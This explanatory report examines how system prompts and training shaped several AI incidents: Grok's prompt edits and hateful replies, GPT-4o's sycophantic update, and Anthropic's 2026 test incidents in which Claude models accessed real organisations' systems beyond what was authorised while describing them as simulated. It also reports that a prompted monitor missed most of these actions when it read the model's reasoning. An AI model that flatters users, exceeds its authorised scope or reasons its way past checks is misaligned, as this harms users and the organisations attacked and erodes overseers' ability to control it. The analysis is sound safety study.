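Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when users of the social network X tag it in a post. On 14 May 2025 it began answering questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photo from a dog show captioned "is this true?" and got the same kind of reply. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) reported that fixes came the same day and that the replies appeared to have stopped spreading by the next day.

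In a similar incident in February, an xAI employee changed the prompt without asking anyone, and Grok briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Fortune (2025). Users on X noticed the new instruction. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

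Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Late on 7 July, an update to the software around the model had added a set of old instructions to the prompt. xAI switched off the replies about 16 hours later and deleted the instructions. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the behaviour to three of them: not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI found that these instructions made Grok follow the hateful posts in a thread when it should have declined. Hostile text can push even a tuned model towards bad behaviour, and here the system prompt also instructed the model to match the tone of that text.

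xAI also said that the underlying language model was not the cause and that other services using it were unaffected. If so, the same weights produced acceptable answers with one prompt and Nazi propaganda with another, and a few lines of text were enough to overcome whatever refusals xAI had trained.

Outsiders can't fully check this explanation, because xAI had made another change to the prompt just before the incident. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the new text told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if it could support them. xAI said it had tested the instructions separately to find the ones responsible, but its statement gave no figures.

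The New York Times came closer to a controlled experiment. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right. But about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to a passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. A business version of Grok without these prompts gave more neutral answers. The test concerned political opinions, not refusals, but it confirms that changing only the prompt can shift a tuned model's answers, though not always in the direction the prompt's author wants.

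A new prompt can reach every user almost at once, without a training run. This let xAI reverse both harmful changes within about a day, but it also let one edit in the middle of the night change the bot's replies across X by the next day. Neither change went through the tests that xAI says it runs before a release. The May edit bypassed the company's review, and the July text came in through other software.

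Later problems led to more prompt edits. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025), a software developer, noted that xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. *Who Controls the Conversation* (2026) reproduces several such edits from one week and warns that users may mistake the effect of a prompt for a fixed trait of the model.

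### GPT-4o's sycophancy

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The failure came at least partly from training, and OpenAI had to repair it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

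OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the new model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked useful alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which often favour agreement. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model.

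The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI evidently didn't think the new prompt was enough, although it published no measurements of how much sycophancy remained.

The original prompt may also have been part of the problem. Willison quotes OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the company launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". A leaked copy included the instruction to "adapt to the user's tone and preference", which resembles one of the lines xAI later blamed for Grok's behaviour. The first fix may therefore have worked partly by removing a bad instruction. OpenAI's longer account covers the training changes but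 not how much the original prompt contributed.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should act, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Training rewarded several things, including compliance with the specification, so the other rewards could outweigh compliance.

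### A false premise in the prompt

In security tests in 2026, Anthropic's models were instructed to break into the systems of fictional companies. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In four incidents, Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. These models were running without the safeguards against such misuse that Anthropic adds to its released models.

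Anthropic first thought that the models had simply mistaken real targets for simulated ones. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it revised this view and called the behaviour misaligned. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action on its own, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in the results of only 1% of its actions.

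A false statement at the start would not normally produce this result under Bayes' rule. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and the model then sees independent signs that are each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven such signs multiply the odds of the real internet by 3⁷, or 2,187, making it about twice as likely as a simulation. Mythos 5 saw far more than seven signs, although they weren't all independent.

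To find out what would have changed the models' behaviour, Anthropic edited the transcripts and replayed them from the middle.

| Model | Text added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that a system was real | At one decision point, it said the system might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | It never took the planned step by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
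| Mythos 5 | A user's reminder of what the task covered | It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It interacted with the real target in 23% of replays, down from 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A user's message forbidding access | It never interacted with the real target |
| Internal research model | Permission to end a task that had become impossible | It always stopped within four turns of losing its original target |

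Clear instructions worked well when the models had just read them. But after three turns of Mythos 5's own activity, the reminder had lost more than half its effect. Anthropic suspects that the model continued largely because it had already started, and that having started also biased how it read the evidence. In the experiments where agents took over a badly managed investment fund, the agents showed a similar tendency.

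The false premise probably made it easier for the models to justify continuing, but it can't fully explain their behaviour. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. None of the original prompts specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions. The replays also start partway through each run, so they can't show what the models would have done if the prompt had been accurate from the start.

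Training seems to have contributed too. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulations, which may bias a model towards concluding that it is in one when it is unsure. Anthropic also trained a version of Mythos 5 on some tasks meant to teach it to respect boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded only giving up. It released a version trained without these tasks, because employees found that version much more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference. Anthropic now considers this choice a mistake. In a later experiment, more training of this kind lowered a score for biased reasoning from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The released model scored 4.1. As with GPT-4o, the developers had weak signs of a problem and chose the version that people preferred to use.

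### How developers combine prompts and training

Developers now use training to shape general behaviour, and system prompts for product-specific needs and quick fixes. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change both its training and its system prompts to discourage flattery. It also added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests and said that concerns about behaviour could block a release. Its system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's testing, lists reduced sycophancy among the improvements. xAI says it tests each new model alone and then with the prompt and tools that Grok uses on X.

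Anthropic adds further checks around the trained model, some of which are prompted models. One is Claude Opus 4.8, prompted to look for sabotage and recklessness in transcripts. When Anthropic tried this monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Another check, which reviews each action before an agent takes it, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

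Newer training has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports that recent models still sometimes reason in this biased way.

Publishing prompts and specifications lets outsiders compare a company's intentions with its product's behaviour, but only if the published text is complete. xAI blamed the July incident on a line about political correctness, but Willison found that the line didn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts.

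### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports rarely show how often a failure occurs. Anthropic's first search found three incidents, covering six runs, among about 141,000 test transcripts, or roughly one run in 23,500. But many of the 141,000 runs may have given the model no reason or opportunity to leave the exercise. The 82% rate, by contrast, comes from a test designed to provoke harmful actions, so neither figure indicates how often Mythos 5 would behave this way in ordinary use.

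Public attention also affects which failures people hear about. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) counted 698 incidents in posts by users. One, in which an AI agent deleted someone's email, accounted for 112 posts, while others that had also gone viral accounted for only four. A strange public reply from Grok is easy to notice and share, but a model that gives bad medical advice in private conversations could do more harm and never appear in such a collection.

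Most incidents also lack a control. OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o's training and its system prompt at about the same time, so readers can't tell from its account how much each change mattered. The Times and Anthropic had to recreate the conditions afterwards to vary one thing at a time. No company has reported running the same product with safety rules only in the prompt for some users and only in the weights for others.

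A company can miss failures when it searches its own records. In its first scan, Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts in which the models had internet access. It found them in August 2026, while preparing material for outside investigators, and discovered a fourth incident that had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.
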